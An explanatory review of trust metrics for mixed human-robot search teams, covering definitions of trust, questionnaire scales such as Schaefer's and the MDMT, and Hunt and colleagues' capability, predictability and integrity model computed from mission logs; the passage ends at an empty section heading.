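# Trust metrics that both humans and robots can use in mixed teams

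## Trust in a human-robot team and how people are asked about it

A human-robot team is a group in which people and partly autonomous machines share a task, such as searching a damaged building or dealing with a suspect package. Each member has to judge how far to rely on the others, and researchers study that judgement as trust. A trust metric is a rule that turns observations, or answers to questions, into a value for how much one member trusts another. Most are questionnaires that psychologists and human-factors researchers wrote for people to fill in. In a smaller and newer body of work, researchers look for metrics that a robot could also compute and apply to its human teammates.

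*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) describes a test environment designed for a team of one person and two small wheeled rovers searching a building while a second person coordinates from outside. Camera-readable tags stand in for the hazards of a real site. Some are about a metre from the floor, for the person, and others about twenty centimetres up, for the rovers. A tag may mark an area as safe or dangerous for humans, indicate a high or low level of radiation, or flag a package that needs inspecting. The person searching will therefore sometimes enter a room relying on a reading that only a rover has taken.

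### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

When the searcher does that, she is the trustor, the member who relies on another, and the rover is the trustee, the member she relies on. Definitions of trust between them usually start from a paper about people in organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trustor expects the other to do something that matters to her, and accepts that vulnerability whether or not she can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. If every room in the building were harmless, sending a rover ahead would require no trust, because she would lose nothing from a wrong reading.

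Mayer and colleagues took some care to separate trust from things that resemble it. People cooperate with colleagues they do not trust when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, since the threat removes most of the risk. Predictability is not enough either. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is perfectly predictable, and nobody becomes keener to bring him bad news as a result. A rover that stalls every time it meets loose rubble is predictable in the same unhelpful way. (Hunt and colleagues, who count predictability as one of three elements of trust beside capability and integrity, tie it to the team's goals, which gets round most of this difficulty.)

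Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, and the 1995 model divides it into three parts: ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit in it) and integrity (keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable). How much the trustor trusts the trustee depends on how she perceives these parts and on her general propensity to trust. That propensity differs from person to person, so two searchers can watch the same rover do the same things and trust it to different degrees. Ability is specific to a domain. A rover may read tags well but choose routes badly, in which case "do you trust the rover?" has no single answer.

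The 1995 definition is a little awkward to apply to machines because it covers only a trustee whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, and it is debatable whether a rover counts. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition many robot researchers have adopted, defines trust more broadly as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or automation. The review's rough counterparts to ability, integrity and benevolence are performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose is easier to accept for a rover than benevolence is, because designers can state their intention in a manual.

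Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. The searcher may trust a rover but have no time to send it ahead, or she may doubt it but follow its reading anyway because she has too much else to do.

Experiments on emergency evacuation show that people's ratings of a robot can be a poor predictor of whether they will follow it. In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis, Sycara and Walker review a study in which a real robot guided people through a campus building, first to a waiting room and then out of the building in a fire emergency. For some participants, the robot took a roundabout route to the waiting room. Most of them still did not rate it as a bad guide, and even those who rated it poorly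 followed it in the emergency. In an earlier simulation by the same experimenters, people gave unreliable robots lower ratings and also followed them less. Because ratings and behaviour agreed in the simulation but not in the building, it is risky to use either as a substitute for the other.

### Trust that matches the teammate

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the teammate is for the task. Lee and See plot trust against the true capability of the automation, with calibrated trust along the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the line, and undertrust, which they call distrust, lies below it. Overtrust leads people to misuse a machine, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills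 rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. More trust is therefore not always better, and Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) argue in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that designers should calibrate people's trust in robots rather than try to maximise it.

Besides the diagonal, Lee and See's account includes resolution and specificity. Suppose a rover reads 95 of 100 tags correctly in a clear corridor and 60 of 100 in smoke. If a searcher trusts it almost equally in both places, her trust has poor resolution, meaning that a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. If her trust does not fall until ten minutes after the smoke arrives, it has low temporal specificity. If she stops trusting the rover to steer because it misread a tag, her trust has low functional specificity, since it does not distinguish one function of the rover from another.

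To use that diagonal, a researcher has to measure trust and capability on the same scale. If a teammate reads 60 tags in 100 correctly and gets a trust rating of 5 out of 7, it isn't obvious whether the trust is higher or lower than the capability. Without a way to convert one into the other, a researcher can say whether trust rises and falls with capability, but not whether there is too much trust.

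Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee a good team, either. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points to conflicting results on whether it improves joint performance. One explanation it cites is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly at the same times. If smoke blocks both the searcher's view and the rover's camera, knowing when the rover will fail doesn't help her, because she can't see either. It can also make sense for her to rely on a rover that reads tags worse than she does, if that frees her for something more important.

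### From a pair to a team

Most of this theory is about one person and one machine. The search team has four members, counting the coordinator, and each can trust each of the other three to a different degree. That makes twelve relationships, or n(n − 1) for a team of n. Four are a person's trust in a rover, four are a rover's trust in a person, two are between the people and two are between the rovers. Because ability depends on the task, each relationship needs a separate value for each task. Even three tasks (reading tags, choosing routes and reporting back) produce 36 values, all of which can change during the mission.

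Huang and colleagues named this situation in the title of their 2020 paper, *Distributed dynamic team trust in human, artificial intelligence, and robot teaming*. They object that traditional measures are mostly static and deal with one user's trust in one artificial agent. In a team, a person's trust in a robot also affects that person's trust in the other people, and how far those people trust the robot. If the coordinator hears over the radio that the searcher has ignored a rover's warning, the coordinator may trust the rover less without having seen it do anything wrong, or may begin to doubt the searcher. Huang and colleagues propose starting with the context and the stakeholders, then defining the trust relationships in the network, and only then measuring them.

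The National Academies committee agrees that trust spreads through reputation and gossip, and expects these social influences to matter more as machines gain autonomy. But the model of trust it reproduces covers only two agents. *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human AI teams* (2023) sets out a framework of the relationships and levels of trust within a human-AI team, and describes both experiments and theoretical models of team trust as scarce.

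Component-level trust is trust in one particular teammate, and system-wide trust is trust in the team or robot system as a whole. How far distrust spreads from one component to the rest of the system is an empirical question. In work on automated control that Lewis and colleagues review, a fault in one subsystem made operators distrust other functions controlled by that subsystem, but not independent subsystems, even similar ones. If people treat rovers the same way, a bad camera on one rover might make them distrust its navigation too, but not its twin. This is only an analogy, though, and people may well generalise from one machine to another when the two are identical and side by side.

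The timing of faults also affects trust. In an early experiment by Lee and Moray, which Lewis and colleagues also describe, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials of continual faults, then recovered slowly even though the faults continued. In later experiments, people supervised a robot navigating a course of labelled boxes. A drop in the robot's reliability lowered the trust they reported afterwards most when it came in the middle or last part of the run. A rating taken at the end of a mission therefore reflects when things went wrong as well as how often.

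Members of emergency teams may never have worked together. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) examines swift trust, the provisional trust that members who have just met must extend to one another to start work. Because they share no history, they have little to calibrate this trust against in the first minutes. Software agents that have to choose partners among strangers face the same difficulty, which researchers on multi-agent systems call the cold start problem.

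### Three questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask people about it. The questionnaires used for this are all called trust measures, but they vary more than the shared name suggests.

The scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 has twelve statements about a system, which the respondent rates from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The researcher reverses the answers to negative statements, such as "The system is deceptive", so that a 2 becomes a 6, before combining them with the rest. The developers collected words that people connect with trust and derived the twelve statements from clusters of those words. Lewis and colleagues see this origin as the scale's weakness, because the statements concern automation in general rather than an actual system. They suspect that the scale measures a person's propensity to trust more than trust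 in the particular machine, and they cite a study in which changes in reliability affected scores on other trust scales but not on this one. This is only one study, but if the result holds generally, a rover could become much worse at reading tags without any change in the searcher's score.

People answer Schaefer's 2016 Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) in percentages. Each item completes a question. Some follow "What % of the time will this robot be…" with words such as "dependable", "predictable" and "unresponsive", and others follow a parallel question with phrases such as "provide feedback" and "follow directions". The full version has forty items and the short one has fourteen. The researcher reverses the scores for negative items and then averages all the items to get a score between 0 and 100.

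This format comes closest to putting trust and capability on one scale. If the searcher answers that a rover will be reliable 90 per cent of the time, and its log shows that it read 60 per cent of tags correctly, she overtrusts it, provided that by "reliable" she means reading tags correctly. Only some items allow this comparison, because the full scale also covers what percentage of the time the robot will be "friendly" and "conscious", which nobody can check against a log.

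Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires, checked Schaefer's paper against thirteen points of good practice and gave it 31 per cent (*Trust Perception Scale-HRI*, 2024). They found no definition of trust in it, no reliability figure and no analysis of how the items group together, and they could identify only eleven of the fourteen short-form items. The low mark may partly reflect what Schaefer included in that one paper, because Lewis and colleagues describe an analysis that found four groups of items, corresponding roughly to capability, behaviour, task and appearance. They also report that ratings changed with the robot's reliability in a validation exercise with only 21 participants.

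Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is based on a definition of trust in which the trustor expects some mix of good performance and good character. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists all sixteen items, which fall into four dimensions of four items each. Performance trust consists of the "reliable" dimension, with items such as "consistent" and "someone you can count on", and the "capable" dimension, with items such as "meticulous" and "skilled". Moral trust consists of the "sincere" dimension, which includes "candid" and "genuine", and the "ethical" dimension, which includes "has integrity" and "principled".

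Respondents rate each word from 0 to 7 or tick a box if it does not fit, and the researcher averages the ratings within each group of words. *MDMT*, Ullman and Malle's (2019) guide to the measure, says that it also works for trust between humans. It could therefore cover the six of the search team's twelve relationships in which a person is the trustor.

It is less certain that there are four dimensions. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle divided 798 participants among 32 conditions, about 25 to each. Each condition paired one of four scenarios with an improvement or decline in the robot's behaviour on one of the four dimensions. The changes moved the ratings on each dimension, but the overall pattern fitted two components better than four, one combining reliable and capable, the other ethical and sincere. A later version of the measure has five dimensions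 (reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent) under the same two broad factors, performance and morality.

The HRI Scale Database scores the sixteen-item version at 62 per cent, twice the score of Schaefer's scale, although its reviewers found no test of validity in the paper they checked. The database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust – version 2* (2024) notes that much of the evidence for the newer version is in Ullman's dissertation. A team choosing between the two versions will find the older one better documented and its evidence easier to look up.

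### Where the answers mislead

Words in the moral items, such as "sincere", may not mean anything when applied to a rover. *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark et al., 2021) tested this by letting participants mark an item as not applicable to the robot in the study or to robots in general. The first study used a non-humanoid robot in a fire evacuation scenario, which is close to the search team's situation. Participants marked several items as not applicable, including "This robot is principled". In a second study, with a humanoid robot playing a game, the frequency of both answers changed, although the answer about robots in general should not depend on which robot participants had just seen.

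Overall trust scores held up reasonably well despite these answers, but they are hard to interpret. On a questionnaire with no way to opt out, a respondent who finds a question senseless still has to choose a number and may settle on the middle one. A 4 out of 7 for "sincere" could mean moderate trust, no opinion, or a belief that sincerity doesn't apply to rovers. Other respondents may reinterpret the word to suit a machine, taking "has integrity" to mean, for example, that the software is sound. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues see a tension between researchers' wish for one questionnaire that fits many kinds of robot and their wish to explore social aspects of trust, such as benevolence, that fit only some.

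Researchers also alter the scales, as two recent studies using Schaefer's items show. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) keeps the percentages but uses twelve items. Two of these, on whether the robot was "trustworthy" and whether it answered the questions asked, are not among Schaefer's forty, and "unresponsive" has become "responsive". *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) replaces the percentages with five levels of agreement, so that "agree" stands for 61 to 80 per cent of the time and "strongly disagree" for 0 to 20. A searcher who thinks a rover reliable 62 per cent of the time therefore gives the same answer as one who thinks it reliable 79 per cent of the time. Of the study's fourteen items, two are about whether the robot acts responsibly, and "friendly" and "pleasant" are not among the identified short-form items. The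 changes may suit each experiment, but they make scores from the two studies hard to compare.

These studies at least started from a published scale. According to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), some experimenters write a questionnaire for a single study and never validate it.

Reversing the scores of negative items, so that a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6 for trust, makes a more basic assumption that distrust is simply the low end of trust. The National Academies committee thinks this may be wrong for closely interacting teams, and cites theory and experiments that treat distrust as a separate though related attitude. It also notes that after a highly reliable machine fails, people tend to split into a high-trust group and a low-trust group, and that differences in their general willingness to trust do not explain this split well. An average score across the two groups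 would describe very few of the people in them.

The 2021 review found that researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires after the event. Lewis and colleagues explain that questionnaires intrude on the task. They describe a nine-item scale, validated with American, Taiwanese and Turkish respondents, that its developers meant for repeated use. Even with this scale, the searcher would have to give 27 answers a round to rate three teammates, while working in a building that may be on fire. Other experimenters had people press a button at intervals to show whether their trust had gone up or down. This is far quicker, but it records only the direction of change and works most easily when there is one robot to judge.

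None of these remedies helps when a rover is the trustor. Hunt and colleagues point out that self-report questionnaires assume cognitive and cultural abilities that robots do not have. A rover has no attitude to report when asked whether the searcher is "genuine". A programmer could make it output a number, but would still have to decide what the rover should observe to arrive at that number, and the questionnaires do not help with that decision. Hunt and colleagues also think robots' trust in people has had less attention generally. A shared metric would have to turn what both people and robots can observe during a mission into a value, using a rule that a robot can run and a person can understand. It would have to do this for every direction of trust and for each task, without stopping the work, and soon enough to affect the next decision.

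## Defining trust by capability, predictability and integrity

Before a rover can compute its trust in the searcher, somebody has to define trust. Hunt and colleagues define it by a teammate's capability, its predictability and the integrity its actions show. They took these three elements from the computer scientists Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh, whose *What is it like to trust a rock?* (2022) sets out a general model of how people decide whether to trust AI and other artefacts, and takes a functionalist view of those decisions. Marsh explains in *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of an online textbook, that on this view how a thing works matters less than whether it does what one would expect of it. A rover that checks on an unreliable teammate more often and leaves a reliable one alone is therefore behaving as a trustor would, whether or not it has an attitude of trust.

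In Lewis and Marsh's model, the trustors are people. Hunt and colleagues apply capability, predictability and integrity to trust in every direction, including a rover's trust in a person, which the questionnaires could not cover.

### Three questions about a teammate

Capability means that a teammate is the most appropriate one for a given task in the present situation. For example, a rover is the right choice for a tag twenty centimetres off the floor, but not for one at a metre. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2023) add availability: the teammate has to be in the right place and free to act. A fully working rover with a perfect camera therefore has little capability for the tag in front of the searcher if it is busy at the other end of the building.

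A teammate is predictable if it acts in a way that fits the team's goals and principles and its own situation. For example, a predictable rover that finishes one room drives to the nearest unsearched one instead of returning to a room it has already covered. Baber and colleagues instead describe predictability as the probability that the teammate will complete the function, which can lead to a different judgment of the same rover. A rover that reads 60 of every 100 tags in smoke acts as expected when it stops at a tag, but it has only a 60% chance of getting a reading. Hunt and colleagues use both meanings in the same paper, so a programmer would have to pick one.

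A teammate has integrity if it acts to support the team and its agreed principles. To study integrity, Hunt and colleagues built a conflict of interest into their planned experiment. Each scan uses some of a rover's energy, and the experimenters could reward the rover for staying in the building as long as possible, so it would gain by scanning less. If it skips the tag outside a room that the searcher is about to enter, it saves battery, but she goes in without the information from that scan.

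Predictability and integrity overlap as worded, since both refer to the team's principles, but they depend on different factors. Capability depends on the task, the object and the agent's goals. Predictability depends on capability and context, meaning where and when the action takes place. Integrity depends on predictability and the reason for the action. Hunt and colleagues call each dependence a function but do not specify its form.

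Suppose a low tag marks the entrance to a storeroom. An observer assesses a rover's capability by inferring that it can read such tags and has the goal of marking hazards. To assess predictability, the observer estimates the rover's chance of getting a reading before the searcher arrives in five minutes, and lowers that estimate because the corridor is full of smoke. The rover then heads for the tag instead of its charging point. The observer rates this action well for integrity because it fits the team's priorities.

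When trust is built in this order, a mistake about capability affects the later judgments. If the searcher thinks the rover's camera is worse than it is, she will also underrate its chance of success, and she may see a sensible attempt as a waste of the team's time. Observers can also rate a clumsy teammate lower on integrity, because they judge an action partly by how likely it was to work. In Mayer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a lack of ability lowers trust directly and need not affect perceived integrity.

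Defining trust by three elements also means tracking more values. Hunt and colleagues write T₁₂ for the first agent's trust in the second and make it depend on running estimates of capability (C₁₂), predictability (P₁₂) and integrity (I₁₂). For the search team's twelve relationships and three tasks, this raises the number of values from 36 to 108. The researchers propose that each member track whether an estimate is rising or falling, and do not assume that members can measure all three elements with equal certainty.

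### Goals, principles and values

Because integrity depends on the reason for an action, Hunt and colleagues need an account of what counts as a good reason. They offer a hierarchy of goals, values and legal principles, and illustrate it with bomb disposal. The goal, an end fixed in advance, is to defuse the bomb. A legal principle, here that nobody should die, limits how the team may do it. Values are ends that an individual, a team or a society thinks worth pursuing. Acting on social values, the team might accept a death in defusing the bomb if that saves many others, while acting on team values, it might accept one so long as it can carry on with its mission. They sum this up as "Principles command; values recommend; goals direct." Unlike values, which people trade off against one another, a principle is either valid or invalid.

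The bomb example only partly fits the theory, in which values guide decisions that principles don't cover. Here a principle does cover the decision, and the social value recommends going against it. A robot whose programmers treated principles as hard limits would refuse to continue, though a commander might order it to. Hunt and colleagues add that people will need to filter principles through values that suit the situation, which seems right for people. For a robot, it means that the part of the hierarchy programmers can write down depends on a part that, according to Hunt and colleagues, they probably cannot write down.

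They argue that robots and people can share goals and principles, but that social values must stay with people, whether team members, overseers, regulators or other stakeholders. They describe values as preferences that people share, and say that the actions these values support vary with context. They doubt that anyone can define social values clearly enough for a machine to use them to evaluate an action. They also cite research in which people were averse to machines making moral decisions, though this concerns whether people would accept such machines, not whether engineers could build them.

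In 2009 Ronald Arkin and colleagues proposed an "ethical governor" for a weapons system, which could overrule the choice of a target if that choice broke a rule. This check is attractive because it is explicit and works the same way every time. Hunt and colleagues don't object to such rules, because they count them as coded legal principles. But some laws require judgement. The law of armed conflict, for example, prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so somebody has to weigh one against the other. If a principle can require that kind of judgement, the line between principles that a robot can hold and values that it can't is harder to draw than Hunt and colleagues suggest.

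Alan Winfield and colleagues' 2014 "consequence engine" accounts for context by simulating the outcomes of actions. A rover with such an engine might simulate the next minute twice, once with itself continuing to map and once with itself blocking a doorway, and predict that the searcher will walk into radiation only if it continues mapping. Its programmers would not need to have foreseen that situation. Hunt and colleagues reply that the programmers have still coded values, since they had to choose a moral framework for ranking the outcomes. This is true, but the ranking is often easy, since hardly anyone would consider an unfinished map worse than an injured colleague. The objection is strongest when every available action harms somebody.

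In 2023, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi tried coding moral frameworks into agents using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to choose. The agents played repeated games that set selfish choices against social ones, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Besides the game's usual reward, each agent received a moral reward modelled on an ethical theory. Agents with different theories played in systematically different ways, some more cooperative and some more exploitative. So programmers can code at least a simple version of a value and change what an agent does, but the experimenters had to choose the theories themselves.

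The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. When people rank "warn the searcher" above "finish the map" in a rover's priorities, they have already put a value into the rover. Hunt and colleagues are really arguing that people should set the order and be able to change it during a mission. Hunt held to this three years later in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026), which gives the human members a continuing duty to keep the robot's goals in line with the team's values. If a robot has to choose between watching a target building and helping to evacuate a civilian, Webb and Hunt say, it should ideally pass the decision to a human teammate. The best reason for this is that somebody has to answer for the choice, and a rover can't. But the robot must first recognise that it faces a moral question, which requires some coded idea of what matters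 to people, and it must do so while it can still reach a teammate by radio.

Leaving values to people also makes the metric less shared. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply similarly to humans and robots except for the "why". A rover judges an action by the team's goal priorities and its codified principles, while a person also judges it by values. If the searcher stopped scanning tags to sit with an injured stranger, the coordinator would probably think better of her, but the rover would record that she had abandoned a team goal unless helping strangers was on the list of priorities.

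### Integrity as a property of actions

Hunt and colleagues assess integrity for each action in its context. They acknowledge that this is unusual, because people usually think of integrity as part of someone's character. If a rover skips a tag in an empty wing to save battery, nobody is worse off and the action is judged neutral. If scanning a similar tag would have helped a teammate, skipping it is judged negatively. An action that benefits both the rover and the team is still judged negatively if it breaks a set principle, such as a law.

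This definition suits machines, whose selfishness tends to come from their specification. The reasons Baber and colleagues give for a teammate behaving selfishly all concern how people set its goals. Designers may have built it for work that only one agent can usefully do. They may have based its goals on its capability alone and overlooked wider constraints. Or the mission may have imposed constraints that nobody predicted. Each of these reasons implies that the goals need adjusting, not that the teammate has a flaw of character.

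Baber and colleagues' own definition of integrity is stricter than the one in Hunt and colleagues' paper, and can be impossible to meet. They simulated four agents finding their way out of a maze, some of which could collect tokens or release trapped teammates. They write that integrity requires a member's activity to violate none of the mission's "values and priority measures". Two of these measures are to minimise time and to maximise tokens, which they admit might conflict. Taken literally, the rule would deny integrity both to an agent that makes a detour for a token and to one that walks past it. Judging each action in its context avoids this problem, because an observer can decide that the token mattered more at that moment.

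Reputation represents a teammate's character as a stored record of how their past actions were judged for integrity. Teammates who have seen different actions may hold different reputations for the same member, but they can share what they know. Hunt and colleagues think of reputation mainly as lasting for one mission. Strangers have no record, so programmers might have a rover assume that people will behave prosocially until it has evidence to the contrary. Expectations also depend on context, so a teammate's selfish record is little cause for worry when selfishness would not harm the team.

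A similar idea appears in promise theory, which describes how agents cooperate by making and keeping promises. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) defines trustworthiness as a single quantity that sums up the history of dealings with an agent and its promises. Another part of trust determines how often the trustor checks on the agent, and a trustor that trusts an agent completely never checks. A rover that promised a reading but couldn't get one because of smoke would have a broken promise in its history, but it could keep its reputation for integrity if its teammates allowed for the smoke.

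Hunt and colleagues favor judging actions because it lets a robot raise or lower its estimate of a teammate's integrity without a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. By contrast, a robot architecture described by the University of Manchester combines a probabilistic theory of mind with a memory of past episodes, so that the robot can evaluate how trustworthy its sources of information are. Its developers tested it with methods from developmental psychology. Such a robot could in principle distinguish a mistaken teammate from a dishonest one, but it has to make more inferences, any of which could be wrong.

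Hunt and colleagues rely on theory of mind more than they suggest. They describe a teammate working at the limit of its ability. Observers who think it is pursuing a selfish goal see recklessness and trust it less, while those who think it is pursuing the team's goal see it taking a risk for others and trust it more. The teammate's movements are the same in both cases, so trust depends on the goal that observers infer. Inferring a goal from actions is a modest form of theory of mind. Hunt and colleagues avoid only inferences about the beliefs and motives behind the goal.

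Sometimes trust depends on why a robot acted as it did, which its actions may not show. A rover that drives past an injured person because its camera missed them acts the same way as one that detected the person and carried on. Human teammates can misjudge the reason. In a study that Webb and Hunt describe, experimenters cut communications and one participant complained that the robot "didn't come to help us", though it had received no call.

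Good deeds done for bad reasons are harder to deal with. The searcher might, for example, help a trapped rover only when she knows that the coordinator is watching. Her reputation would rise, and everyone would be misled about how she would act once the video link failed. A member who knew how the score worked could go further, building up credit through easy favours and then using it to carry out one serious betrayal. It would help to give more weight to favours that take effort, and to treat "the coordinator is watching" as part of the context, provided that someone records it. Deliberate deception is perhaps a small worry among rovers that one fire service owns and programs, but it is a larger one with people, or with a robot that an attacker has taken over.

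Even without deception, an action can be hard to classify. In the experiment in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, points that members collected for a shared task represented higher integrity, and points from individual tasks represented lower integrity. The experimenters noted that individual points might also demonstrate capability. An individual point could then raise a member's assessed capability and lower their assessed integrity, and its effect on overall trust would depend on how the designer weighted the two.

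Marsh gives a general defence of leaving motives out in *The Elephant in the Room*, another chapter of the textbook. On this view, to trust is to accept that things may go wrong, and this places no moral duty on the trustee, which may not even know it is trusted. People trust horses, for example, to stand calmly while a stranger grooms them. RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly defines trust in AI as holding expectations of its behaviour "without reference to intentionality or morality". Hunt and colleagues drop motive but keep morality, because observers still compare actions with principles. Webb and Hunt say that integrity in this sense effectively covers the moral side of Malle and Ullman's questionnaire. This overstates the overlap, since the questionnaire's items include "genuine" and "candid", and a person can do all the right things without being either.

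### Other definitions a machine could hold

Several definitions of trust include competence and predictability but differ on what else to include. Mayer and colleagues listed ability, benevolence and integrity, and Dietz and Den Hartog later added predictability, according to *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (2019). *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) describes Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, which bases trust on beliefs about competence, predictability and willingness. Banu, in *Whom Do We Trust?*, argues that competence, predictability and responsiveness are together necessary and sufficient for judging someone trustworthy.

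Benevolence, willingness and responsiveness all concern how the trustee is disposed towards a task or a person, which is what a rover's sensors are least able to detect. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) cites earlier modellers' warning that ability, benevolence and integrity, as Mayer and colleagues describe them, have uniquely human implications. In Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model, each trustor decides which principles are acceptable, so two trustors can judge the same trustee's integrity differently and both be right. Integrity in Hunt and colleagues' sense has a practical advantage because, if the principles belong to the team, the searcher and both rovers can use one standard.

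Marsh's formula, which dates from a 1994 thesis, was an early attempt to give software agents a notion of trust, and the textbook presents it in this form:

T(x, y, α) = U(x, α) × I(x, α) × T̂(x, y)

This is the trust of x in y in situation α. U is what x stands to gain (its utility), I is how important the situation is to x, and T̂ is x's estimate of how far it can trust y in general, which might be an average over past dealings. An optimistic agent could use the best of those dealings instead of the average. If y is a stranger and x has no other information, x uses a basic level of trust that it applies to everyone. The agent then compares the result with a cooperation threshold, which is the perceived risk divided by y's perceived competence and multiplied by importance. This threshold is close to Hunt and colleagues' trust requirement, the level of trust that a task needs in its present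 circumstances.

Suppose the searcher is deciding whether to let a rover check a room. If the utility is 0.8, the importance 0.9 and the estimate 0.7, her situational trust is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.50. With a risk of 0.4 and a competence of 0.8, the threshold is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.45. Her trust is above the threshold, so she sends the rover in. If smoke reduces the rover's competence to 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.60 and she doesn't send it.

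A person can follow every step of this calculation, as Marsh intended. Oddly, though, the decision is the same however much the room matters, because importance multiplies both the trust and the threshold and so cancels out. Trust also rises with what the trustor stands to gain, even if the trustee has not changed, which makes it awkward to compare with the trustee's actual reliability. Finally, the formula does not distinguish a teammate who failed from one who put its own interests first.

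Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin define trust as the trustor's belief that the trustee will act to reduce the trustor's risk, in a situation where the trustor has put its outcomes at risk. A robot can represent this definition as a table of payoffs. Suppose a correct reading from the rover is worth 10 to the searcher, a wrong one is worth -50, and doing without the rover is worth 0. On average, she gains by relying on the rover if its chance of being right is above about 83 per cent. The table also shows whether the situation calls for trust at all, which it wouldn't if a wrong reading did her no harm. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to Interdependence*, observe that game theory and human-robot interaction have developed distinct theories of trust for over three decades. Wagner and Arkin's definition connects the two. Its weakness in a damaged building is that somebody has to supply the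 payoffs, and choosing a number for a wrong radiation reading is a value judgement.

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw approach trust through interdependence, or what team members need from one another to do a job. Their method, Coactive Design, breaks an activity into functions. For each function, it records whether each member can perform it alone, with less than full reliability, only with support or not at all, and whether that member can support someone else. Baber and colleagues turned these grades into scores from 3 to 0 for the agents in their maze. The agent that collected tokens and the "neutral" agent both totalled 9 as performers, although only the collector could gather tokens and the neutral agent was much better at helping teammates. The total roughly indicates how flexible a member is, but a teammate deciding whom to call needs the separate scores. This kind of analysis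 shows where trust is needed, but it is less useful for judging whether a member who could help will choose to.

Schroepfer and Pradalier argued in 2023 that no single definition of trust will serve. As Webb and Hunt report it, researchers from different disciplines define trust differently because they study different things. Some mean a state inside the trustor, and others mean behaviour in a situation and the outside factors that affect it. A psychologist who wants to know why the searcher feels uneasy and an engineer who wants a rover to decide whether to recheck a tag may both be right to use the word "trust", yet be unable to use each other's definitions. Webb and Hunt place their own approach nearer to the study of behaviour, and they kept capability, predictability and integrity because both people and robots can use them. Having many definitions is a bigger problem for a team than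 for a research field. If the searcher reports high trust because she thinks a rover is on her side, and the rover reports high trust because the searcher has read 95 tags in 100 correctly, the coordinator cannot sensibly compare the two numbers, even though they look alike.

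## Turning mission records into an estimate of a teammate

Two trust scores are easier to compare if both come from the same kind of record. In the test environment that Hunt and colleagues designed, every action by a person or a rover produces a log entry with the same fields, including the agent's ID, the time, the location, the object and the action. When the searcher scans a tag with her tablet, the entry might be "searcher, 14:03, storeroom door, tag 7, scan".

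The entries go to a central server, which also stores the team's messages and positions, so the coordinator and the rovers can work from the same history, at least while the radio works. If the link fails, communication and recording may both stop. Records can also go missing for more ordinary reasons. In the experiment reported in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, 22 people each searched a large room with two rovers, and the experimenters lost the movement data for two participants.

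Some events produce no log entry. If the searcher calls a rover and it does nothing, the log contains her call but no reply. A programmer has to decide when a missing reply counts as an event, for example by treating a call as unanswered after 30 seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds, the same mission would contain fewer unanswered calls and the rover would look more responsive.

### When, where, what, who and why

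Hunt and colleagues sort what members need to know about a teammate's action into five categories. Some of this information comes straight from the log, and some has to be inferred.

| Category | Recorded | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| When | Time of the action; history of earlier actions | The teammate's next action, from the mission plan |
| Where | Position of a fixed object, such as a tag; path travelled | Nothing |
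| What | Object used; task performed on it | Nothing |
| Who | Teammate's identity; reputation | The teammate's goal, from the mission plan |
| Why | Nothing | For robots: how well the two members' goal priorities fit together, and whether the action complies with coded principles. For people: the same, plus performance criteria, constraints and what makes an outcome acceptable, from individual, team and social values |

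Reputation is in the recorded column because the system stores it, so a wrong judgement about integrity made ten minutes earlier can be mistaken for a fact.

Only "why" differs between humans and robots, because only people bring values to it. The other four categories don't depend on values. Humans and robots read the same time from a clock and the same position from a tag, and a rover can look up a task in the mission plan as easily as a person can.

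An observer has to make inferences about a teammate well before asking "why", because even capability depends partly on the teammate's goal. Hunt and colleagues describe an agent with two goals, to mark hazards by scanning tags and to build a map. The mission plan lists the tasks that serve each goal, and some tasks serve both. A rover driving down a corridor could be pursuing either goal. If it stops and points its camera at a tag, marking hazards becomes the better explanation.

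### How a belief network works

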